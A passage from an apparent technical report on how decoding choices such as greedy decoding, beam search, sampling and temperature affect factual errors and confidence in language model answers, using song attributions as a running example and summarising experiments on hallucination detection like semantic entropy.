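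Yoshida and colleagues describe how small risks add up in sampled text. In their example, each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of such stories would produce ten misspellings per sample on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives a far smaller chance, but 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003.) The most probable story would have no errors, because the correct spelling of every word is the most likely one. This is a reason to use greedy decoding or beam search when the model gives the correct facts the highest probability. For an obscure song, the right name may not be the most probable one, and then the most probable answer is also false. Wan and colleagues give the example of a news summary in which the most likely next word is "World", but only the less likely "British" leads to a summary that matches the article.

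Holtzman and colleagues print two continuations by GPT-2 Large of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The beam search version attributes the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, a real university, and then repeats its name until the text ends. The plain sampling version quotes a "Professor Chuperas Omwell", apparently an invented person. The story was fiction, so there was no correct name in either case. These are only two texts, but they suggest that searching for probable text tends to attach a false claim to a well-known name, while unrestricted sampling is more likely to invent an unfamiliar one.

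A model tends to fit the rest of its answer to the name it has sampled, so some decoders, such as factual-nucleus sampling and delayed beam search, vary the randomness within a sentence.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

At temperature zero, decoding is effectively greedy, so the same question should always get the same answer, but on real servers it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The same multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, so Thinking Machines Lab considers a common explanation incomplete. That explanation attributes the problem to the unpredictable order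 in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish.

A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and the last digits of the results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences build up through the model's layers and from one token to the next. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the most probable token usually stays in first place. If two tokens are almost tied, however, their order can flip, and the rest of the text may then differ.

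Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, which begins Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is in New York City. A near tie between two singers would matter more, because the same user could get "Joe Marsh" and "Ella Reed" at different times, depending on how many other people were using the server. In the worked example, "Joe" leads "Ella" by 0.05, which is far too much for rounding to overturn.

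Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a sampler's draws, isn't enough to prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the seed doesn't control the server's arithmetic. Besides batch size, differences in hardware, software and numerical precision also make outputs diverge, as Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

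Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, added a mode based on this work. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), other serving software has begun to adopt such routines. With them, a model that answers "Joe Marsh" by greedy decoding would give that answer every time.

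Users of commercial models often can't choose the decoder. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is off.

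## What experiments show about decoders and factual errors

No published experiment appears to have compared greedy decoding, beam search and sampling on explanations of songs, books or sayings. Soi and colleagues changed how models chose tokens when answering questions about music, but their methods compare probabilities with and without a recording, so they don't apply to a typed question about a song. The evidence on ordinary decoders comes from other factual writing, such as encyclopedia topics, news summaries and trivia answers.

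### Beam search and top-k sampling on Wikipedia topics

The most detailed comparison is also one of the oldest. Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, had a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on news articles, write about the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. Each prompt consisted of a page's title and opening sentence. The model continued for 256 tokens, and the researchers checked the first five sentences against Wikipedia, which could support a sentence, refute it or do neither. They then calculated two shares:

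share of all sentences = supported / all sentences

share of checkable sentences = supported / (supported + refuted)

A decoder that states few facts but gets them right has a low share of all sentences and a high share of checkable ones.

An automatic checker graded all the text, and people graded the continuations of 200 prompts. The human grades, shown in the table, are more reliable because the checker identified only 46% of the supported sentences and 6% of the refuted ones. The five decoders below ranked in the same order by share of checkable sentences under both methods.

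| Decoder | Repetitive sentences | Supported, of all sentences | Supported, of checkable sentences | Supported and not repeated, of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 16.0% | 27.2% | 41.4% | 20.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 35.6% | 32.5% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Beam search | 38.7% | 44.6% | 64.6% | 20.1% |
| Beam search with blocking | 31.6% | 38.2% | 56.9% | 19.7% |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0% | 35.4% | 50.2% | 23.3% |

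Beam search did much better than the other two methods on checkable sentences, but greedy decoding beat top-k sampling by less than one percentage point. Greedy decoding may have produced more false sentences than top-k sampling. Together, the two shares imply that Wikipedia refuted roughly 44% of all greedy sentences, 39% of top-k sentences and 24% of beam sentences, though these are estimates because each share is an average over the prompts. Greedy decoding still scored higher than top-k sampling because it also produced more supported sentences, but many of them were repeats.

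However, the top-k setting was unusually cautious, with k at 2. Massarelli and colleagues chose this value because it gave the most supported, non-repeated sentences with their smallest model. They also tested top-p sampling with p at 0.4, but people did not grade that text. Larger values of k or p led to more false sentences, so sampling at the usual settings would probably have given worse results than those in the table.

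One example shows how a single random choice can spoil an accurate account. Text generated with top-k sampling about the gangster Whitey Bulger correctly gave his sentence as two life terms plus five years, but added that he "was released in 2014" and in the next sentence described him as dead in a prison cell.

Some of beam search's lead may come from copying. One prompt described Princess Margaret as the younger daughter of King George VI, and beam search repeated that description word for word in three sentences. The prompt came from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia would support any copy of it. Counting each repeated sentence only once removes beam search's lead over top-k sampling in supported sentences, as the last column shows, but a sentence copied from the prompt still counts once. That one copy could matter a lot, because with the smallest model beam search wrote only about two different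 sentences out of five, compared with more than four for top-k sampling.

Developers sometimes reduce repetition by blocking, which forbids the decoder to produce a sequence of tokens that has already appeared. Massarelli and colleagues blocked sequences of 20 tokens, and beam search then repeated nearly the same sentence with a word or two changed. In the text about Princess Margaret, the "younger daughter" became the "eldest daughter" and then the "oldest child", both of which are false. Blocking can thus make a model replace a true statement with a false one. An explanation of a song may need to repeat the title and the singer's name several times, so a strict block could make the model change them too.

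### Delayed beam search

Massarelli and colleagues also proposed delayed beam search, which samples the first few tokens of each sentence and finishes the sentence with beam search. The best version sampled only the first token, from the 100 most probable, and then used a beam of six. A different opening word often leads to a different fact. For example, a sentence that starts with "Born" will probably give a birthplace, while one that starts with "After" has to mention a later event.

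This method produced the largest share of non-repeated supported sentences in the human grading, 23.3%, and reduced repetition from 38.7% to 25.0%. But the supported share of checkable sentences fell from beam search's 64.6% to 50.2%. In the delayed version of Princess Margaret's life, she correctly marries the photographer Antony Armstrong-Jones in 1960, but then marries Group Captain Peter Townsend after her divorce in 1978. She never remarried, though she had considered marrying Townsend in the 1950s. A sentence that opens with "After divorcing" needs another event, and the search completed it with a name closely associated with hers.

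An explanation of a song could go wrong in the same way. If the sampler starts a sentence with "Inspired", beam search has to complete it by naming what inspired the song, even if the model never learned that.

### Greedy decoding and top-p sampling at five model sizes

Greedy decoding did better in a larger experiment with looser sampling. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared it with top-p sampling at 0.9 on models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They gave the models true and false statements to continue, and compared the results with the relevant Wikipedia articles. Their main measure concerns names, in a broad sense that includes people, places and dates:

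name error = names missing from the article / all names in the text

These are the results for true prompts.

| Parameters | Name error, greedy | Name error, top-p | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 45.2% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 19.4% | 0.1% |
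| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Greedy decoding had a lower name error than top-p sampling at every model size, by 12 to 15 percentage points. Model size mattered even more. The largest model had a lower error with top-p sampling than the 1.3-billion-parameter model had with greedy decoding.

The measure probably exaggerates the difference between decoders because it counts a name as an error if the article doesn't mention it, even when the statement is true. Sampled text is more varied, so it is likely to include more true names from outside the article, while greedy text often repeats names. But the difference also appeared when a separate program checked whether Wikipedia supported the text. With the largest model, the program found support for 31.9% of greedy texts and 11.8% of sampled ones.

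With greedy decoding, the largest model also wrote incorrectly that the film *The Best of Me* was based on a novel of the same name by Gayle Forman. Nicholas Sparks wrote the novel. Lee and colleagues point out that Forman writes similar novels and suggest that the model mixed up names that appear in similar contexts. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so setting the temperature to zero could not have prevented this error.

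False prompts raised the error rate under both decoders. For the largest model, it rose from 20.9% to 28.0% with greedy decoding and from 33.3% to 40.5% with top-p sampling. After the false statement that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, greedy decoding continued the pattern and produced the same claim about too much red meat, sugar and fat. A user who asks about a nonexistent song also supplies a false premise, and these results give no reason to expect greedy decoding to reject it.

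### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. In their example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains nothing false yet, but the model's ending, "a Lutheran minister", makes the sentence false. They therefore designed factual-nucleus sampling, a form of top-p sampling in which the threshold shrinks as the sentence goes on:

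pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the position of the token in the sentence, p is the starting threshold, λ sets how fast it shrinks, and ω is a floor. The threshold returns to p at the start of each new sentence. With p at 0.9, λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, it falls as follows:

| Position in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

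In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, shrinking the threshold without resetting it lowered the name error from 52.4% to 41.1% but raised repetition from 0.2% to 30.7%. Resetting the threshold at each new sentence cut repetition to 10.3%, and adding the floor cut it to 7.1%. The finished method had a name error of 42.1%, not far above greedy decoding's 39.9%, and about a fifth of greedy decoding's repetition.

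The method assumes that the risky words come late in a sentence, as in "The song was recorded by Ella Reed", but an answer may also begin with the name. With the invented probabilities used earlier for Ella Reed and the three Joes, if the name comes at the very start of the answer, the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.81. The answers are then 35% right, 40% wrong and 25% "I don't know", exactly as with ordinary top-p sampling at 0.9. If the same choice came at the sixth and seventh tokens, the thresholds would be 0.53 and 0.48, and the answers would be 47% right and 53% wrong, with no abstentions. A developer using this decoder would need to consider how the model words its answers.

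Changes to training reduced errors more than changes to the decoder. Lee and colleagues trained the same model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's name to each sentence and having the model learn only from the second half of the sentence. Wikipedia sentences often say only "he" or "she", and the added name tells the model whom the fact is about. With factual-nucleus sampling, the model's name error fell from 42.1% to 23.6%. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text made almost no difference.

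### Comparisons on conversations, summaries and chatbots

Beam search has also done well when the model has a source text. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) compared decoders in dialogue systems that look up documents before replying. Beam search had the highest word overlap with the reference replies. Top-p sampling with a low p scored almost as high on that measure but lower on overlap with the source facts, so its replies were probably just as fluent but less accurate. Top-k sampling and top-p sampling with a high p did worse on all four measures.

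In summaries, random sampling seems to do less harm with newer models. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) scored summaries out of 100 for how well they agreed with the original text. News summaries by BART, a 2019 model, scored 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 with random sampling. Those by a LLaMA model scored 86.1, 83.6 and 67.3, in the same order. The LLaMA model's scores were closer together on summaries of online posts, at 91.4, 90.7 and 83.7. If a model gives most of the probability to accurate words, a random draw will usually pick one of them.

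When a chatbot answers from memory, the results are less consistent. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four decoders on Llama 2-Chat 7B with about 200 questions in each of five subjects. GPT-4 split each answer into factual statements and judged them from its own knowledge. Its judgements matched human ones more than 91% of the time in every subject. The table shows the average share of false statements in an answer.

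| Subject | Greedy | Top-p (0.5) | Top-k (20) | Beam of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 26.7% | 34.5% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| Finance | 24.6% | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.1% |
| Science | 14.1% | 15.1% | 15.8% | 14.6% |
| Education | 27.7% | 25.5% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| General knowledge | 33.2% | 30.7% | 31.0% | 29.2% |
| Average of the five | 25.2% | 25.4% | 25.6% | 24.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that sampling causes more errors in professional subjects and greedy decoding causes more in open-ended ones. They count biomedicine and science as professional and the other three subjects as open-ended. Llama's results fit this pattern in all five subjects. ChatGPT's fit in all but general knowledge, where it made fewer false statements with greedy decoding (17.9%) than with top-p sampling (19.1%). Outside biomedicine, most differences are a few percentage points, and with 200 questions per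 subject, some could be due to chance. Averaged over the five subjects, the four decoders are within about one percentage point of each other.

The choice of questions may partly explain why no decoder stood out. The researchers kept only questions to which ChatGPT had given three dissimilar answers, so many probably concerned facts that models had not learned well. Greedy decoding helps less on such questions because the most probable answer is often wrong.

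Li and colleagues also tried factual-nucleus sampling on the same Llama model. It produced fewer false statements than ordinary top-p sampling in biomedicine and science, but more in finance, education and general knowledge. The advantage that Lee and colleagues measured on continuations of Wikipedia statements didn't carry over fully to a chatbot's answers, so it may not carry over to songs either.

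The choice of decoder also made little difference to how often a small model made things up when answering questions about images. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 3B did so in 34% of answers with either greedy decoding or beam search, and in 36% with top-p sampling. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) used decoders to regenerate facts for a hallucination detector, and found that the detector worked better with beam search than with greedy decoding in most settings. That result doesn't show that beam search made fewer errors.

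### Three recent tests of temperature

Experiments on temperature seem to contradict each other. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found that accuracy fell as temperature rose for all five models and all three question sets they tested. For each model and set, they took 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature zero and asked each one ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. The smaller Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

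This design could only show a decline, because every model started with a perfect score. It leaves out questions that a model gets wrong at temperature zero but sometimes gets right at a higher temperature. The Ella Reed example would be one, since greedy decoding never gives the right name. The experiment measures how reliably a model still gives its correct answers as the temperature rises, but doesn't establish which temperature gives the most correct answers overall.

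Fastowski and colleagues ranked the answers by a score that combines the model's initial certainty with the temperature at which it stopped being right at least half the time. Answers that named a person or group, as an attribution to an artist does, were the least stable, and numbers were the most stable. The researchers suggest that names are more fragile because they usually take more tokens, and each token is another chance to go wrong. The test also cut every answer off after five tokens, which may have made names seem more fragile. At a high temperature, a model might begin with an extra phrase and reach the limit before it finished the name.

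Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested how 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered questions about documents in the prompt. Roig generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that were not in the documents, or about details that a document left out. Any specific answer to these counted as a fabrication. Each model ran eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

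Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less and got stuck in endless loops less often at higher temperatures. Such loops could be 48 times as frequent at zero as at 1. One exception was DeepSeek V3.1, whose fabrication rate with 128,000 tokens of documents rose from 7.7% at zero to 9.8% at 1.

One possible reason, which Roig's experiment doesn't test, is that when an abstention is slightly less probable than a made-up answer, the model sometimes abstains under sampling but never at temperature zero.

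In the third experiment, temperature had almost no effect. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions each. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. A claim counted as a hallucination if the citation was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at 1. The average for GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was 77.1% at zero, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Rates for single subjects changed a little more, but in no consistent direction. For example, GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was 67.7% at zero, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1.

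### Why the temperature results differ

| Study | Task | Temperatures | What it counted | Result of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastowski and colleagues | Short answers from memory | 0.2 to 2.0 | Originally correct answers that stayed correct | Fewer in every model |
| Roig | Questions about supplied documents | 0 to 1 | Correct answers, and fabrications | Often lower accuracy, but less fabrication in most models |
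| Fan and colleagues | Long answers, mostly with citations | 0 to 1 | False or unsupported claims among all claims | Almost no change |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies counted. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at temperature zero. At a temperature of 1, it gets 12 of those 60 wrong, but gets 12 of the other 40 right. Fastowski and colleagues' method covers only the original 60, so accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Counting all the answers, as in *HALLUHARD*, gives 60 correct both times. Both results are accurate, but a user would still notice a difference, because a fifth of the previously correct answers are now wrong.

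The studies also used different temperatures. Half the temperatures that Fastowski and colleagues tested were above 1, which makes unlikely tokens more probable than they are under the model's own distribution. Neither of the other studies went above 1.

The effect of decoding also depends on the model. The steepest declines were in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, while *HALLUHARD* tested much larger ones. Larger models may concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, so that sampling at a temperature of 1 usually picks the same words as greedy decoding. The summarisation scores fit this explanation, and so do the results from Zhang, Press and colleagues' senator questions, on which GPT-4 made nearly the same number of errors at every temperature they tried.

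Which kind of error is most common depends on the task. In Roig's experiment, the correct answer is either in the prompt or missing from it, so the model needs to find it or abstain. The questions in *HALLUHARD* require specialised knowledge that the models often lack, and changing the temperature cannot supply it. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which found that setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations on clinical questions.

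### Decoder settings in current products

Many of these comparisons include decoding methods that users of commercial chatbots can't choose. Li and colleagues could test only greedy decoding and top-p sampling on ChatGPT, because OpenAI's interface didn't offer the others. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. People who run an open-weight model themselves can still use beam search, since they control the decoder.

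Temperature is adjustable on some commercial models but not on others, and this can change from one version to the next.

| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | Fixed, according to Fan and colleagues, though a thread on OpenAI's forum reports that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off |
| Gemini 3 | Adjustable, but Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 |
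| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adjustable; Fan and colleagues ran it at 0 and 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ignored, according to OpenRouter |
| GLM-4.7 | Adjustable; Fan and colleagues ran it at 0, 0.6 and 1 |

Google warns, in guidance quoted by Fan and colleagues, that temperatures below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Roig found that open-weight models fell into endless loops more often at temperature zero, so the usual advice to choose zero for factual questions could make answers worse. Companies may set different rules for newer models, so developers need to check the documentation for the version they use.

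### What carries over to songs

These results are most likely to apply to well-known songs. If a model has learned who recorded a hit, the right name usually has the highest probability, and random sampling can only move the answer away from it. Lee and colleagues found more name errors with top-p sampling at all five model sizes, and Fastowski and colleagues found that names were the least stable answers. Both findings support greedy decoding or a low temperature for this kind of question. The benefit is probably small with current large models, which seldom seem to get a well-known fact wrong because of sampling at a temperature of 1.

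The studies of summaries and document-based conversation apply when the user pastes in the lyrics or the system retrieves a page about the song. Greedy decoding and beam search should then help the model keep to the text. The studies apply less well to a question that contains only a title, because the model has no source text to follow. Massarelli and colleagues' result for beam search is also doubtful for such questions, because their prompts contained a true sentence that the decoder could safely repeat, while a question about a song may contain no facts beyond its title.

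There is little reason to expect any decoder to be reliably more accurate for obscure songs. Massarelli and colleagues chose the most visited Wikipedia pages because the training text was likely to cover them well, and mention that random pages gave lower shares of supported sentences. When the model hasn't learned the artist's name, the most probable name may belong to someone similar, as with Gayle Forman. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, warns that beam search can reinforce an error when the most probable text is false. Greedy decoding has the same problem, and sampling would only vary the name.

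Questions about songs that don't exist most resemble Roig's questions about missing people and things. If the same pattern holds, temperature zero could make a model more likely to explain an invented title. But Roig's models could search the documents in the prompt, while a model asked about a song has only its memory. Fan and colleagues ran a separate test without documents, which included questions about invented artworks and real ones by little-known artists. The models abstained more often on the invented works and made up more answers about the obscure ones. An obscure real song may therefore be more likely to lead to a made-up answer than an invented one. The decoder could also matter more for obscure songs, because the model's probabilities are more evenly split between giving a name and abstaining.

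These experiments provide little evidence about invented meanings, because they check statements against Wikipedia, a document or a judge's knowledge, which often can't settle whether an interpretation of a song is right. A vague interpretation may even improve a decoder's score. Massarelli and colleagues' share of checkable sentences leaves out anything that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, so "a story of love and loss" would not lower it, while a specific but wrong account of the song's origin would count as an error.

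A direct test would give the same model famous, obscure and invented songs, run each decoder several times, and count wrong names, unfounded meanings and abstentions separately. It should include more than one model, because the choice of model usually matters more than the decoder. In Roig's study, overall accuracy differed by 72 percentage points between the best and worst models. In the six models Roig examined more closely, varying the temperature changed accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points.

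## How confident a false reference is

An answer about a song can be confident in three ways. The model may give the answer's words a high probability, it may give the same answer whenever it is asked again, and the wording may sound certain. A reader normally sees only the wording, which can sound certain even when the model would usually have answered differently.

In the earlier example of Joe and Ella, greedy decoding always gives "Joe Marsh", although plain sampling would produce that name in only about one run out of six. If the chatbot writes "Joe Marsh recorded this song", the sentence reads just like one about a hit that the model would credit to the same singer in every sampled run.

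Probability and agreement can differ too, because there are many ways to word one answer. A model might write "It was Joe Marsh", "Joe Marsh sang it" or "That's a Joe Marsh song". Each sentence has a low probability, but all three name the same singer.

### What each decoder hides

People often test an answer by asking the question again, but the decoding method limits what they can learn. With greedy decoding or beam search, the model repeats the same name, except occasionally when options are nearly tied and the server is busy, so a false name looks as stable as a true one. Sampling at a temperature of 1 also produces other names, but at a low temperature the answers agree more often than the model's probabilities would suggest.

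Beam search does keep alternatives, but the user sees only the winner. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, use the other candidates to estimate how uncertain an answer is. They note that sampling is wasteful for short answers, since 30% to 50% of the samples repeat an earlier one, while the candidates in a beam are all different. They weight each candidate b by its share of the beam's total probability and compare it with the answer y:

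uncertainty = Σ wᵢ × (1 − s(bᵢ, y)), where wᵢ = P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bⱼ)

Here s is the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose beam search returns three different singers, with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the names count as completely dissimilar, the uncertainty of the first is 0.4.

Fadeeva and colleagues prove that this estimate, when made from M beam candidates, is more accurate than one made from M samples if the candidates together hold more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability, which is about 84% for ten candidates. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions they checked met this condition, but it is stricter than necessary, and beam search gave better estimates than sampling across six sets of questions.

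None of these decoders makes an answer sound less certain by itself. This follows from how decoders work, not from an experiment. A decoder can choose the word "Probably" only if the model gives it some probability. If a model would begin three answers in ten with "Probably" and the rest with a flat statement, sampling would sometimes include the word and greedy decoding would leave it out. Whether the word appears where the model is unsure depends on the model's training.

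### Semantic entropy

To measure agreement, a program has to recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then calculate

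semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c).

Suppose someone asks five times who recorded "Package Delivery Blues", the song that ChatGPT invented for Lev, and gets these answers:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "Big Bill Broonzy" | Broonzy |
| "It was Big Bill Broonzy" | Broonzy |
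| "Broonzy recorded it" | Broonzy |
| "Muddy Waters" | Waters |
| "Lightnin' Hopkins" | Hopkins |

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. Five different singers would give 1.61, the maximum for five answers, and five answers of "Broonzy" would give 0. A program that compared only the wording would treat all five answers as different and always give 1.61.

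Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy based on wording averaged 0.691. These scores count every kind of error. They expect semantic entropy to do better when tested only on errors that depend on the random seed, which are the only errors they call confabulations.

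An explanation of a song contains several claims, so two samples might differ only because one discusses the lyrics and the other the recording. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with biographies by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers to those questions. In one case, though, the grouping separated answers with a full date from one that gave only the year, so the measure wrongly flagged a correct answer.

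A semantic entropy of zero means only that the samples agree. If all five answers had named Broonzy, the song still wouldn't exist.

### Certain errors about things a model knows

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a paper from February 2025, looked for an especially awkward kind of error, in which a model is certain of a wrong answer although it knows the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the work that October. Both studies used the same steps on models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

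1. Ask a trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the reference answer, the model counts as knowing it.
2. Ask again after a different introduction. The February study used a child's request for help with a school project, and a story about two students that contained deliberate spelling mistakes. For its measurements of certainty, *HACK* used 56 more ordinary prompts, such as an instruction to be clear and accurate.
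3. If the greedy answer is now wrong, measure how certain the model was.

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that token and the next most probable one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers rated certain and right answers rated uncertain. This made it harder to find errors made with certainty, but in *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge still passed the threshold. In the February study, the range was 10% to 40%.

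These percentages are shares of a small group of errors. With a sample of ten ordinary prompts, models answered wrongly on about 4% to 11% of the questions they knew the answers to, so highly confident errors would affect at most a few percent of those questions. The researchers also used chosen introductions to provoke the errors, and they acknowledge that errors in everyday use may have other causes.

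Two of the examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* involve creative works. When asked who wrote "The Climb", Llama 3.1 8B first answered "alexander", correctly, since Jessi Alexander co-wrote the song. After the child's introduction, it named Miley Cyrus, who sang it. The first token had a probability of only 0.42, but the semantic entropy was almost zero. The chat version of Mistral 7B correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but then named J.K. Rowling instead, with a probability of 0.99. Both wrong names are closely connected to the work, as in the association errors that Cheang and colleagues describe.

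These errors are not confabulations in the sense used here, because the models had the knowledge, but a reader could not tell them from confabulations.

In *HACK*, the high-certainty errors that Mistral made under one kind of prompt overlapped by 40.6% on average with those under another, when certainty was measured by token probability. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 13.6%, which suggests that the high-certainty errors were not just noise. Training as a chatbot seems to increase certainty. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's had one of at least 0.9. The February study found more high-certainty errors when it calculated semantic entropy from samples at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1.

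### Why agreement does not prove truth

A model asked about an obscure song often lacks the right answer, and these two studies left such cases out. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included them. It compared each wrong greedy answer with 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. When a larger model is wrong, it is therefore more likely to repeat the same error in every sample.

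Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which by definition always agree. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 compared with 0.86 to 0.96, and the definition does not explain that drop. Different models seldom made the same error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5 14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

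Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found the problem in newer models too. They tested seven tasks, including trivia and financial summaries, and sampled most questions ten times. All the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, depending on the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, not far from chance.

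Their grouping method may explain some of this. It measured similarity by comparing lists of numbers that represent whole answers, so two long summaries that differed in one name could end up in the same group. Two explanations that told the same story about a song but credited different singers could also be grouped together.

Token probabilities sometimes helped detect hallucinations when agreement between samples didn't. A score based on these probabilities reached 0.56 to 0.81 for GPT-5.4. But among hallucinations whose samples all agreed, 21% to 56% had less token uncertainty than a typical correct answer.

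### Asking the model for a number

A user can ask a model how confident it is instead of measuring its confidence. In May 2026, Ravikumar tested this in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, using a task like Lev's request for songs. Ravikumar gave four models the last 30 items that a user had watched, bought or visited, and asked each model to recommend ten more, with a confidence from 0 to 100 for each item. The models were Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all at temperature zero. Ravikumar then checked whether each recommended title was in the catalogue.

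Two scores compare the stated confidence with the results. For the expected calibration error, Ravikumar sorted the recommendations into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap in each band:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |share in the catalogue − average confidence|

Here n_b is the number of recommendations in band b, and n is the total. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the title is in the catalogue and 0 if it isn't. At 80% confidence, the squared error is 0.04 for a listed title and 0.64 for an unlisted one. Lower is better for both scores.

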